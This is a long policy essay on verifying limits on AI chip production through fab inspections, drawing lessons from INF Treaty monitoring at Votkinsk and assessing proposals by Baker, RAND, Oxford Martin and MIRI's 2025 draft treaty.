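
The Soviet inspectors at Magna had no X-ray machine and measured cargo by hand. The 1989 agreement gave them access to every missile or stage at least 3.25 m long and 1.02 m across. Votkinsk's single rail line suggests that it was less busy than Magna, where 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left in an average week, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The inspectors had to observe every departure.

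Several rules protected what the host wanted to keep secret. Inspectors had to notify the host before patrolling the perimeter, and on patrol they could check only that the fence was intact and that nobody had moved anything over or through it. The host examined all their equipment and could have any item removed that could do more than the treaty required. The 1989 agreement also refers to parts of a missile that the two governments had excluded from imaging. Any X-ray machine the Soviets later installed at Magna would have needed design features that prevented it from imaging those parts.

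### Staff and costs

Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant. Each could propose up to 200 people, and the host could reject any of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes the start of work in July 1988, when four people at a time watched the gate around the clock and inspectors patrolled the 4.7 km perimeter in pairs. At the end of each month, both sides signed a report of the measurements.

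Most of the Americans were soon contractors. The Los Angeles Times' *25 Technicians ‘Willing to Sacrifice’ Will Go to the Soviet Union* reported that Hughes Aircraft would send 25 employees to work with five military staff. The Air Force would pay Hughes $1.6 million for the first two months and up to $24.1 million if it extended the contract to five years. That is about $4.8 million a year, or $190,000 per contractor. This figure excludes the military staff and probably much of the equipment and transport, including ten cargo flights in January 1989 alone. Even several times that annual cost would be small compared with the price of a single EUV machine.

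Under the protocol text that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the inspecting country paid for its resident inspectors' food, lodging and medical care. It also paid for the building that housed its X-ray machine. The host paid for the building where inspectors looked inside canisters, which had to have controlled temperature and humidity.

Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined the American team in 1991, described life there in a letter that the Federation of American Scientists published with the official history. Everyone, whatever their speciality, worked several 12-hour shifts a week watching traffic from a small metal building. The 30 residents lived on about two and a half acres. They had to ask permission a day in advance to leave, and the Soviets refused about as often as they agreed.

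### The X-ray dispute of 1990

The Americans wanted the X-ray machine, called CargoScan, more than any other part of the system. A cable would pull each railcar through it, and the image would show whether the missile inside was an SS-20. The US government did not consider its monitoring fully operational without CargoScan, which was still not working at the end of the first year. According to the Federation of American Scientists, in June 1989 Soviet officials still had to approve the technical documents, Soviet engineers had to finish the buildings, and the Americans had to deliver and test the equipment, after which Soviet officials had to approve the equipment and the operating procedures.

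In late February 1990, after the supplementary agreement had authorised the machine, Soviet officials also objected to storing images on magnetic tape and questioned the joint operating procedures and the X-ray safety rules. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American site commander, replied that the treaty and the agreement already entitled him to use the machine.

On 1 March, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. Peterson's team measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused because they had not accepted that CargoScan was ready. Both sides agreed to leave the railcar in the climate-controlled building under American observation while their governments discussed the matter. On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that they were moving the missile out and that more would follow without scans. Peterson declared that the Soviets had denied the United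 States a treaty right. He had photographs taken and the canister opened under the rule allowing eight openings a year. Two more missiles left later that day after only manual checks.

Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in what the Los Angeles Times (1990) described as probably the highest-level complaint made under the treaty until then. Experts from the two governments spent five days at Votkinsk reviewing the machine and its procedures. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and left the machine able to do everything the 1989 agreement allowed. By the end of March, inspectors were scanning the railcars.

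Lifflander (2015), in a newspaper article, called the episode a rare low point in the treaty's implementation. It ended quickly, but it showed how much delay the host's right to approve equipment could cause. The Soviets had accepted X-ray imaging in principle in 1987, but inspectors had to work without it for their first 20 months. During that time, their main check on the contents of a canister was the right to open eight a year. They did not have that check for the two missiles that left on 9 March, and checking the outside by hand could hardly rule out an SS-20.

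Monitoring at plant gates continued after the dispute under the START treaty of 1991, which limited long-range missiles. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* sets out the treaty's own rules for the monitoring equipment. The Moscow Times (2012) reported that START also extended the American mission at Votkinsk beyond its original 13 years.

### Watching the gate of a fab

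Inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore nearly everything that left the plant, which was the most useful feature of gate monitoring. An SS-20 could not fit in a cargo space shorter than 14 m, so they could clear most vehicles with a tape measure. Gate monitoring would lose this advantage at a fab. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 130 grams, so a lot of 25 weighs just over 3 kg, and it fits in a box that one person can carry. By the earlier calculation, that box could hold about 950 good accelerator dies, so inspectors would need to check every van, car and bag.

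Inspectors also couldn't tell what was in a declared box from its size and weight. Wafers printed with accelerators weigh almost the same as wafers printed with phone processors, and they travel in the same carriers. The inspectors would have to open boxes in a cleanroom, because dust ruins unfinished chips. The climate-controlled building at Votkinsk served a similar purpose.

Chip inspectors would also have to open far more containers than the Americans at Votkinsk, who could open eight canisters a year. A company starting 180,000 wafers a month ships about 86,400 lots a year. If one lot in a thousand carried undeclared accelerators, that would be about 86 lots, with some 82,000 good dies. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those lots, inspectors would have to open about 3,000 lots at random each year, or eight a day. A large team could manage this if each check were quick.

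An inspector who opened a box of wafers could check the size of the dies, which is probably the closest equivalent to the length of a missile's second stage. The grid of dies is visible on a patterned wafer, so anyone can count them without studying the circuits. A wafer holds about ten times as many phone processors as large accelerator dies, so a camera too coarse to record the circuitry could tell them apart. The camera could not tell an accelerator from a server processor or networking chip of similar size. A designer could also split an accelerator into smaller dies and join them in the package.

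Negotiators could borrow the INF Treaty's remedy and require permitted chips to differ from restricted ones in some feature that inspectors can measure. This was easier with missiles because there were only two designs to distinguish, and the Soviet Union had already built both. TSMC makes thousands of products, and its customers would resist changing their designs to suit inspectors.

Gate inspectors would be better at tracking large equipment. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus, so a team at the gate could hardly miss one arriving or leaving, even in parts. Tracking these machines would help confirm a fab's declared capacity and show whether anyone had moved machines to an undeclared fab.

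Inspectors at one gate cannot see what other plants are making, and the INF Treaty did not rely on Votkinsk alone. Up to six times a year, for up to three years, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of the shelters at an SS-25 base and display the missiles on their launchers. The Soviets had six hours to comply and had to leave everything in view of American satellites until twelve hours after the request. This gave the United States a second chance to spot an SS-20 that had passed the gate as an SS-25. The equivalent for chips would be inspecting the data centres that use them.

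## Mauricio Baker's 2023 design for fab inspections and later surveys

A chip inspectorate could follow both nuclear precedents by putting people inside the plant and at its gate. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, described in some detail what this might involve. He was then at Stanford University and did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. He called the system hypothetical and said he was not recommending it. He kept mostly to methods governments had already accepted in nuclear treaties, since that record gives some idea of what they will tolerate.

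The treaty Baker imagines would require governments to report the location and identification number of every cutting-edge AI chip on their territory, and the location of the machines that make such chips. Each chip would need built-in features such as an activity log that nobody could alter without leaving traces. Data-centre chips could be kept only in production plants, data centres, storage sites and disposal sites, or in transit between them. Inspectors would look for large numbers of chips kept anywhere else, and for chips whose required features were missing or altered.

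### Checks at the fab

In Baker's design, the fab's operator would report its AI chips and its chipmaking machines. Even a false report is useful, because detailed false claims are easier to disprove than vague ones. Baker gives the example of Syria, which told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, although the shipping documents listed acid filtration as the purpose.

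An operator might report its machines honestly but understate the number of chips they made. To detect this, instruments on the machines or their power supply would monitor production. Inspectors would also compare the fab's purchases of materials with its declared output, and a resident team like the one at Votkinsk would watch the gate for undeclared shipments.

The operator might instead install undeclared machines in a declared fab. Inspectors would compare the building with its declared plans to find secret rooms, and search the known rooms for machines missing from the declaration. They would also track purchases of machines, and the gate team would watch for incoming parts. The IAEA learned the value of such searches from Iraq, which before 1991 came close to making a nuclear weapon in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited.

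None of these checks would find a fab that a government built entirely in secret. To find one, Baker's design relies on satellites, the sales records of equipment and material suppliers, and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious undeclared sites. Tips would probably matter most. The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear plants in four countries, and in three of them (Syria, North Korea and Iran) it learned of the plants mainly from intelligence agencies.

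The remaining fab checks deal with finished chips. To detect diversion, inspectors would choose identity numbers at random from the declared stock and ask the operator to show them those chips. Sites would have to hold chips for a minimum time, so that an operator couldn't claim to have just shipped the ones inspectors asked for. To detect tampering, inspectors would examine a random sample of chips soon after production to check that they had the required features. Baker also considered inspecting the chipmaking machines to check that they were building in those features, but thought this might be harder and more disruptive, and might reveal more secrets.

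Baker counted at least five layers of defence against anyone using many AI chips at undeclared sites, and three against tampering. He judged that one of these layers, which combines the machine instruments, the searches for hidden machines and the random checks on chips, could catch at least 90% of attempts. He based this estimate on the record of similar methods with uranium and missiles, not on a trial in a fab.

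The estimate looks optimistic for a fab that makes many products. An operator could declare a batch of accelerator wafers as phone-processor wafers. Both would use the same blanks and machines, so the operator's purchases, the readings of any instrument that only counted wafers, and the number of boxes the gate team saw leave would all match the declaration. To catch the substitution, someone would have to open the boxes, or the instruments would have to record which mask set printed each wafer.

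The substitution could also be small. Baker assumed that a serious violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. At 38 good dies per wafer, 10,000 chips with one large die each would take about 263 wafers, or 11 lots. A company that starts 180,000 wafers a month would have to mislabel only about one in 8,200 of the 2.16 million wafers it starts in a year. A power meter could not detect a difference that small, even if the operator had secretly added the wafers instead of relabelling declared ones.

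How quickly violations are detected also matters. The United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty about five years after Russia began developing the banned missile. Baker thinks this was probably soon enough, because Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation. But a developer with a hidden stock of chips could train a large model in months.

### Cost, staff and time

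Baker compared the burden of checking AI chips with the burden that governments already accept from the IAEA. He called the results back-of-the-envelope calculations.

| Yearly burden | IAEA | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | About 2,900 | 100–1,000 large data centres of all kinds, plus a small number of fabs |
| Items examined | 25,000 seals and about 140,000 other items | 58,000–580,000 chips |
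| World output lost while inspectors work | 0.002% | 0.006% |

The number of chips to examine comes from a formula that he adapted from Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist who published a plan for monitoring AI chips in the same year:

chips to examine each year = F × log(1 − p) ⁄ log(1 − M ⁄ N)

Here p is the chance of catching a violation, M is the number of chips a violation needs, N is the total number of chips, and F is the number of inspection rounds per year. With one round a year, inspectors would need to examine about 580,000 chips out of 2.5 billion to have a 90% chance of catching a violation involving 10,000 chips. The 2.5 billion figure is deliberately far more than the industry was making. If there were 10 million chips in the world, inspectors would need to examine only about 2,300.

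This formula works only for chips on a list. If listed chips are missing, inspectors who pick identity numbers at random will eventually choose one that the operator can't present, but they will never choose a chip that a fab made and did not declare. Uranium accounting has the same gap when an operator runs undeclared feed through a plant. Random sampling is the cheap part of the scheme, but only the checks at the fab could detect secret production.

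The third comparison has a similar limit because it assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without stopping production, for example by monitoring what goes into and out of the machines. Baker warned that costs could otherwise be much higher. If inspections stopped production for two days a year, as he assumes they do at nuclear plants, a company starting 180,000 wafers a month would lose about 12,000 wafers a year.

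Baker counted inspections and items but not the staff they would require. His nearest precedent for staffing is the 30 monitors at each missile plant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the number of plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. Thirty monitors at each of 20 plants would be 600 people. The Hughes contract for Votkinsk cost roughly $4.8 million a year, so 20 sites would cost about $96 million a year at that rate, in late-1980s prices. Fab teams would probably need to be larger because they would have far more containers to open and instruments to maintain, but even several times this sum would be small for the chip industry.

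Governments would probably find legal powers harder to arrange than money. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors. They expanded during the 1960s to cover all declared nuclear plants in a country, and the agency began to look for undeclared ones only after the discoveries in Iraq. Changes that the IAEA could adopt by majority vote, such as new instruments, came years sooner than those that national legislatures had to ratify. Baker concluded that governments should start early with a limited system whose legal powers allow it to expand.

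Scher and Thiergart rated a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year, and thought physical inspections of data centres could begin immediately if governments allowed them. They estimated that chips able to report their own location securely were at least two years away. A faster version would put a separate security processor beside each chip in a tamper-proof case. They expected this to take one to two years to develop, and another year to make enough units and fit them to existing chips.

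### Fabs or data centres

Inspectors can check at the fab whether a limit on the number of chips is being met, but they can check limits on how chips are used only where the chips run. This explains most of the difference between the later proposals. Shavit wanted to verify rules on training large AI models, so his plan centres on chips in use. As Baker describes it, the chips would keep records of their activity, and inspectors would check randomly chosen chips at a declared site.

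Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, took the same approach in a working paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It had not been through formal peer review. They proposed six largely independent ways of checking how data centres use AI chips:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
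- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

None of the six is a fab inspection. The team chose to account for computation because the rules they had in mind concern models, data and code, which inspectors can learn about only from the machines that process them. But their plan still requires states to verify that nobody has a hidden data centre, and they point out that a system is only as strong as its weakest part.

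In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) also focused on data centres. They judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. States would need to install purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and build a data centre that both sides had checked, where software could examine one side's records without showing them to the other.

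Scher and Thiergart put more weight on the supply chain. They proposed registering the main production plants, inspecting and continuously monitoring the fabs, and following each new chip to its data centre. They doubted that anyone could reliably find secret data centres, because AI chips are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. Searching for the buildings might work if a violation needed more than 50,000 chips in one place. They thought that tracking EUV machines and other critical equipment would probably prevent secret chip production for years, unless highly capable AI systems helped someone find another way to make chips.

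*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists fab inspections and data-centre inspections separately among ten methods. At a fab, inspectors would look for EUV machines, which show what kinds of chip the plant could make. They would calculate an upper limit on its output from its floor area and number of lithography machines, and examine sample chips, possibly halfway through production, for required features. The upper limit is easy to verify but does not show what mix of chips the fab makes. The team named one way to evade inspections, hidden manufacturing capacity, which the search for undeclared machines in Baker's plan is meant to catch.

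One of their precedents, the inspection of commercial chemical plants, may suit foundries better than uranium enrichment does, because chemical plants also often make several products on the same equipment. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects plants that make toxic chemicals and their ingredients. Its inspectors tour the site, agree on a plan, check the plant physically and review its records. The more dangerous the chemicals, the more intensive the inspections. A chip agency could similarly concentrate on the lines that make accelerators.

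The case for inspecting fabs depends partly on how well developers can train a model across several sites. Baker's cost estimate covers only large data centres. Scher and Thiergart feared that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could combine for a large training run, and Harack and colleagues made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that such a run would lose little efficiency. In that case, inspectors would have to visit many small data centres, while the number of fabs would stay the same. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, although few hold AI chips.

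Fab inspections would miss the chips already in use. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart counted millions of them and knew of no central record of their locations. They expected newly made chips to take more than a year to become a large share of the total. A government planning to cheat could also buy or hide chips before the treaty began. Inspectors would therefore need to rely mostly on data centres, purchase records and informants in the early years, and fab records would become more useful as old chips wore out.

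Data-centre checks depend in turn on what happens in the fab, because the chips' activity records would be worthless if a manufacturer had secretly altered the chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of checks that use the chip itself, and Scher and Thiergart wanted governments to examine chip designs and test finished chips for this reason. A rule on AI training could therefore require fab inspections even if nobody wanted to limit the number of chips.

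### The trade-secret objection

A foundry might let inspectors count its machines but object to everything else in these plans. Its most valuable information includes its process recipes, yields and customers' designs, and an inspector's employer might pass any of these to a competitor.

Process recipes are the settings for each of the hundreds of steps a wafer goes through. Foundries find them by long and expensive trial and error, and a rival that had them could skip much of this work. A competitor could also use a foundry's yields to judge how far behind it was, and customers could use them to bargain over prices. A rival government could use them to estimate how many advanced chips the foundry's country could make in a war.

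Customers' designs are a different problem because the foundry does not own them and could not give inspectors the layouts without the customers' permission. Some customers make military equipment, and their governments would also object. A stolen layout would help a competitor copy a chip or an attacker look for weaknesses in it.

These problems would be worse if the inspectors came from a rival state. In an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese officials might expect access to the plants that make Nvidia's chips, and American officials might expect access to SMIC's plants. Each government would suspect the other of sending spies. SMIC would also worry that a list of its machines would show American officials which suppliers had evaded US export controls.

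Nuclear negotiators heard similar complaints from governments that feared industrial espionage by IAEA inspectors, and Japan pressed for especially strict rules on disclosure. According to a 1998 IAEA history that Baker quotes, no government had complained of a leak since 1970 and nobody had substantiated one. This is the agency's own claim, but it covers nearly three decades of inspections at commercial plants. The nuclear-weapon states also eased worries about competition by volunteering their own civilian plants for inspection.

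Reciprocity would reassure chipmakers less. If TSMC and SMIC both opened their plants, TSMC would have much more to lose, because it is years ahead and its recipes would help SMIC catch up, while SMIC's would be of little use to TSMC.

### How far the proposed answers go

The first way to protect a fab's recipes is to control where inspectors go. Wasil and colleagues suggest limited access. Countries hosting nuclear inspections have escorted inspectors and examined their equipment, for example under the IAEA's arrangements for centrifuge halls. Under New START, a later US–Russian treaty, soldiers put soft covers over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their shape. Escorts and covers should protect most recipes, because inspectors don't need to read a machine's settings. They would also help in searches for undeclared machines, which are too large for a cover to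 hide.

They would not protect a design that inspectors needed to see, and inspectors could not identify every accelerator just by counting the dies on a wafer. Scher and Thiergart adopted the American export-control definition of an AI chip, which is based on performance, performance for its size, and whether the maker sells it for data centres. To learn a chip's performance, inspectors would have to test it or study its layout.

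A second answer is sealed instruments that could record wafers, masks or test results and keep the raw data locked inside the plant. The operator would need to trust that the device was not spying, and the inspectors that the operator had not altered it. The Soviet and American governments took 20 months to begin using one X-ray machine at Votkinsk, and a fab might need instruments on dozens of types of machine. The data-centre plans face the same difficulty. Baker and colleagues describe interception devices that both sides would vet, but list the design of suitable devices and tamper-proof cases among the unsolved problems.

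Sealed instruments would suit yields fairly well. A sealed counter at the wafer-test station could record how many dies passed and send inspectors only the total for all accelerators, which would hide the yield on any one product. Inspectors would still need to guard against an operator marking good dies as failures and setting them aside. They could retest a random sample of the rejects or watch the plant destroy them.

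The third answer is to report only a pass or a fail, as Goldston and colleagues proposed for enrichment monitors. A sealed device might compare each wafer with a list of declared designs and signal only whether it matched. The Oxford Martin team's jointly checked data centre could do some of this comparison, although its designers intended it for AI workloads. In principle, this would protect customer designs better than any escort, because no person would see them.

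The method has two weaknesses. First, a trusted person or program must examine each design on the list to confirm that it is what the operator says it is. Second, inspectors must find the cause of each alarm. If the device were wrong once in a thousand lots, a company that ships 86,400 lots a year would have about 86 false alarms, and an inspector could resolve many of these only by looking at the wafer. An operator could also deliberately cause so many harmless alarms that inspectors stopped investigating them.

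The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describing its report, wrote that an ideal scheme would prove compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. The proposals come close to this for recipes and perhaps for yields. They fall furthest short for customer designs, which are also the best evidence of what a fab is making.

Inspectors could avoid part of the problem by counting the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in accelerators, which is less secret and far more standardised than the processors beside it. If they knew how many stacks the three main HBM manufacturers had shipped, and how many each declared accelerator used, they could estimate the number of accelerators without studying any chip layouts. An operator making undeclared accelerators would have to obtain undeclared memory as well, or falsely report some of its declared memory as scrap.

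## The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had also published Scher and Thiergart's survey, released a draft treaty that uses some of the methods described by Baker and the later surveys. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans because they think it would carry an unacceptable risk of human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition and bring in other countries.

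The draft would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Anyone whose chips together have more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them at a site open to inspectors. Article VI covers chip factories as well, so that no new chips go unmonitored.

Two bodies would run the system. The Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would do the technical work, and either country could veto its decisions.

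### What Article VI requires

Under the first paragraph, the CTB coordinates monitoring of every plant that makes or could make AI chips. Monitoring starts with the fabrication of HBM and logic dies and continues through testing, packaging and assembly. Inspectors then follow each chip until it is installed at a declared site. Covering every stage would let them check a fab's figures against the memory maker's and the packaging plant's.

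The second paragraph halts AI chip production at any plant that the CTB cannot monitor. The third releases a plant from monitoring once it has closed or changed its purpose under CTB oversight. This is simple for a plant that closes, but a fab that switches from accelerators to phone processors keeps nearly all the same machines and could switch back with a new mask set and recipe. The CTB should probably release such a fab only after the machines needed to make AI chips have been removed.

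Under the fourth paragraph, members may normally sell AI chips to one another, and the CTB tracks each sale. Sales of chipmaking machines have no such presumption of approval, even between members. The Executive Council must approve them unanimously, after weighing the risk that the buyer will divert the machine or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues propose the stricter rule because an AI chip lasts only a few years, while a machine can make chips for many. A country might otherwise join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. The CTB would normally refuse sales of either to countries outside the treaty.

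Under the unanimity rule, China could veto TSMC's equipment purchases, and the United States could veto SMIC's. The draft defines chipmaking equipment broadly enough to cover most of a fab, including lithography, etching, measuring and packaging machines. The Council could delegate routine approvals to the CTB, but each country would keep its veto.

Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its fabs, might not be able to sign. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest copying this arrangement. Without a similar one, the draft treaty's rules on non-members would cut TSMC off from new machines.

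Paragraphs five and six cover non-AI chips made on a process of 28nm or finer. Members can freely trade these chips and the machines for making them with each other, but need the CTB's authorisation to sell either to outsiders.

### The annual limit

The last paragraph allows the Executive Council to limit the number of AI chips made each year. The limit would leave room to replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses. It is meant to prevent members from building up so much production capacity that one could leave the treaty and quickly develop superintelligence.

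A rough calculation illustrates how the limit might work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. If each lasts five years, replacing them takes about 4 million chips a year. If each chip contains two dies and each wafer yields 38 good dies, that requires about 18,000 wafers a month, a tenth of the 180,000 that TSMC may soon be starting on its 3nm process alone.

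The limit would therefore stop a country from stockpiling chips without reducing its capacity to make them. A fab could use the other nine-tenths of its line for phone and server processors, then switch to accelerators after its government left the treaty. The switch would take months, because a fab needs new masks and each wafer spends about three months in production. To deal with this danger, the draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving and, during that time, to hand over its advanced chipmaking machines or make them permanently unusable. A government that had decided to leave seems very unlikely to do this willingly.

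The draft also does not divide the limit between countries. The Council must agree on any limit, so the United States and China would have to settle their shares first, which may be the hardest part of the negotiation.

### Why the halt clause works as a licence

Under the agreement, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it, chip plants must be monitored or closed. Article VI stops production at any plant the CTB cannot monitor or has not yet begun to monitor, and production may continue only when the CTB declares that acceptable measures are in place. The article never mentions licences, but the effect is much the same, because an operator needs a regulator's approval before it can make AI chips.

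This would put inspectors in a stronger position than the Americans were in at Votkinsk, where missiles kept leaving the plant while the two governments argued over the X-ray machine. The Soviets therefore lost little by delaying. A fab that refused an instrument under Article VI would have to stop making its most profitable products, so its owner would have good reason to settle quickly.

The clause is cruder than an ordinary licence because it has no application procedure, expiry date or standard of approval beyond the word "acceptable". Either Council member could also veto the CTB's declaration, so the United States could keep SMIC from making AI chips even if SMIC passed every inspection, and China could do the same to TSMC's fabs in Arizona. The draft's procedure for disputes also ends with the Council.

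Article VI also has no transition period. Governments would have 120 days to move existing chips into declared sites, but plants without monitoring would have to halt production on the day the treaty takes effect. Read literally, this would stop all AI chip production in the world that day unless inspectors had already set up in the fabs. Negotiators could avoid this by sending inspectors in beforehand or by adding a grace period.

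### What the draft leaves to annexes

Scher and colleagues left several definitions and lists to annexes that they have not written:

- which plants count as AI chip production facilities, and what other "relevant hardware" the CTB should monitor
- a precise definition of an AI chip
- a full list of chipmaking equipment
- the exact production steps to monitor
- the monitoring methods.

The most important gap in the draft is the methods it leaves out. In December 2025, a month after the draft appeared, Brewer and Barnett's *Announcing* (2025) invited applications for an eight-week fellowship at MIRI. Its list of possible projects included detailed technical guidance on monitoring AI chip production during a halt to AI progress. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) covers six papers that its staff and fellow researchers wrote for a July workshop. It mentions tracking newly made chips, but none of the six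 papers is mainly about fabs.

The draft's provisional definition covers circuits designed primarily for AI, such as graphics processors (GPUs), and may also include other hardware that people can adapt for AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from the rest. For data centres, they instead measure a cluster's total computing power, whatever chips it contains. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives it a score of 15,824, which inspectors can compare with the score of any other chip. Fabs have no clusters to measure, so their inspectors would have to classify each design from the layout, or wait until someone had packaged and tested the chip.

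The trade-secret objection is also stronger here than in earlier proposals. Article X requires the CTB to protect commercial secrets, but also to pass everything it receives, including monitoring data and inspection results, to the United States and China without filtering. Chinese officials would therefore see whatever TSMC declared, and American officials would see whatever SMIC declared. The IAEA, by contrast, built its reputation partly on keeping such information from other governments. A workable annex on methods would probably have to rely on sealed instruments that send out very little information, or negotiators would have to change Article X.

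### Which fabs would need a licence

The draft covers plants that could make AI chips as well as those that do, so the annex on plants would need a test of capability. The table compares five possible tests, using the sites described earlier. The 50,000-wafer threshold is only an illustration.

| Test | Plants it would include | Plants it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Process of 28nm or finer | TSMC's leading fabs, Samsung, Intel and SMIC, and many fabs making ordinary chips | Memory and packaging plants, which do not use these node names |
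| Process of 5nm or finer | TSMC's leading fabs, and the newest Samsung and Intel lines | Probably SMIC; memory and packaging plants |
| Owns an EUV machine | TSMC's leading fabs, Samsung, Intel, and memory plants that use EUV | SMIC; packaging plants |
| Over 50,000 wafers a month | TSMC's 3nm fabs, Samsung, Intel, SMIC and SK Hynix, and large fabs of any kind | At least one of TSMC's two 2nm sites in early 2026; any small line |
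| Makes or receives HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron memory plants; packaging plants such as TSMC's CoWoS lines | Most logic fabs, which never handle HBM |

A test based on EUV machines is the easiest to check, since the machines are huge and come from one supplier. But it would miss SMIC, which makes AI chips without them and which American negotiators would most want to cover. Setting the threshold at 28nm would cover SMIC, along with many fabs whose products have nothing to do with AI. Because node names are only labels, the annex would also need to define them by something inspectors could measure.

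Capacity is the least useful test because the draft's other limits are so low. One wafer yields about 38 good accelerator dies, enough for two clusters of 16 H100s if each die performed like an H100. The 950 dies from a single lot could exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, on Scher and colleagues' assumptions about how efficiently the chips run. The dies would still need HBM and packaging, but a large foundry ships tens of thousands of lots a year and could make this one almost unnoticed.

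No single test covers the whole supply chain, but the draft could combine several. Negotiators could require a licence for any plant that owns extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, has made AI chips on older machines, makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), or packages HBM with logic dies. This rule would exempt most fabs that make chips for cars and household appliances. However, it would miss a fab that could make AI chips on older equipment but had not yet done so.

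### Is the supply chain narrow enough to watch?

Scher and colleagues argue that it is, and for now most of the evidence supports them. They estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips for AI, and think only two or three plants support the 5nm process used for most AI chips. They also point to the few makers of HBM and to ASML's monopoly on EUV machines, but concede that China has its own emerging supply chain. The version on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, which inspired the draft, omits that concession.

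The count of plants is already going out of date as TSMC moves its newest accelerators to 3nm and adds fabs. But the number of companies has hardly changed, and inspectors could probably keep up with a few new fabs, since each takes years to build.

China is a more serious exception, even if its output is only 1–2% of America's, as IAPS expects. Scher and colleagues themselves argue, when discussing chips already in use, that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. One per cent of millions of accelerators a year is tens of thousands of chips. SMIC also makes AI chips without EUV machines, so tracking ASML's sales would not rule out a hidden Chinese fab.

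The draft relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to find undeclared fabs. A challenge inspection would give officials access to a suspected site within 24 hours. That should be fast enough, because nobody could clear out a building full of lithography machines in a day while officials searched the vehicles leaving it. But a challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory.

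Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects tracking new chips to be considerably easier than finding those already sold, but only while the industry stays concentrated. He names one speculative threat, a way of making AI chips without today's huge fabs, but thinks it unlikely soon because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. If the supply chain did spread out, he expects that would be hard to reverse.

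### Are AI chips "easily differentiated"?

The second claim is that monitoring would hardly affect other products because phone chips and AI chips are "easily differentiated", even though they share some processes. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips have large amounts of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. They limit this claim to current designs. Elsewhere in their notes on Article VI, they call chips harder to monitor than missiles because a chip's appearance reveals little about its function.

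Both statements can be true, depending on where the inspection happens. At the packaging plant, the HBM makes most accelerators obvious. At the fab, the memory hasn't been added yet, so an inspector would have to find the matrix circuits on a wafer or in a layout. Phone processors have smaller versions of these circuits, but a large accelerator die is still easy to tell from a phone processor by size.

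"Easily differentiated" is a fair description of AI chips compared with phone chips, but inspectors would find it harder to tell them from other large chips. Graphics processors for gaming share much of their design with AI accelerators, and some networking chips use HBM. Groq and Cerebras, two American companies, have built AI accelerators that don't use HBM and instead hold their working data in memory on the processor itself.

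Article VIII of the draft could make inspectors' job easier by restricting research into faster or more efficient AI chips. Designs would change less often, so a list of known accelerators would stay useful for longer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests checking compliance through the foundries, which can see much of their customers' designs. Inspectors could estimate a chip's performance from its design files or by taking apart a finished one, and the companies that sell chip-design software could watch for banned projects. These checks would show whether chips were improving but not how many a fab had made.

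Article VIII also undermines the claim that other products would hardly be affected. It restricts advances in fabricating "AI-relevant chips", but phone and server processors are made with the same leading-edge processes. Although the CTB could allow such research under supervision, a strict reading would hold back the next generation of phone chips.

### Banning new AI chips altogether

As a fallback, Scher and colleagues propose banning all production of new AI chips if governments cannot monitor production or prevent smuggling. Existing chips could keep running permitted AI services under monitoring until they wore out. The ban would remove the risk of anyone diverting new chips made under the treaty, but it would also give up whatever those chips could have contributed outside AI research.

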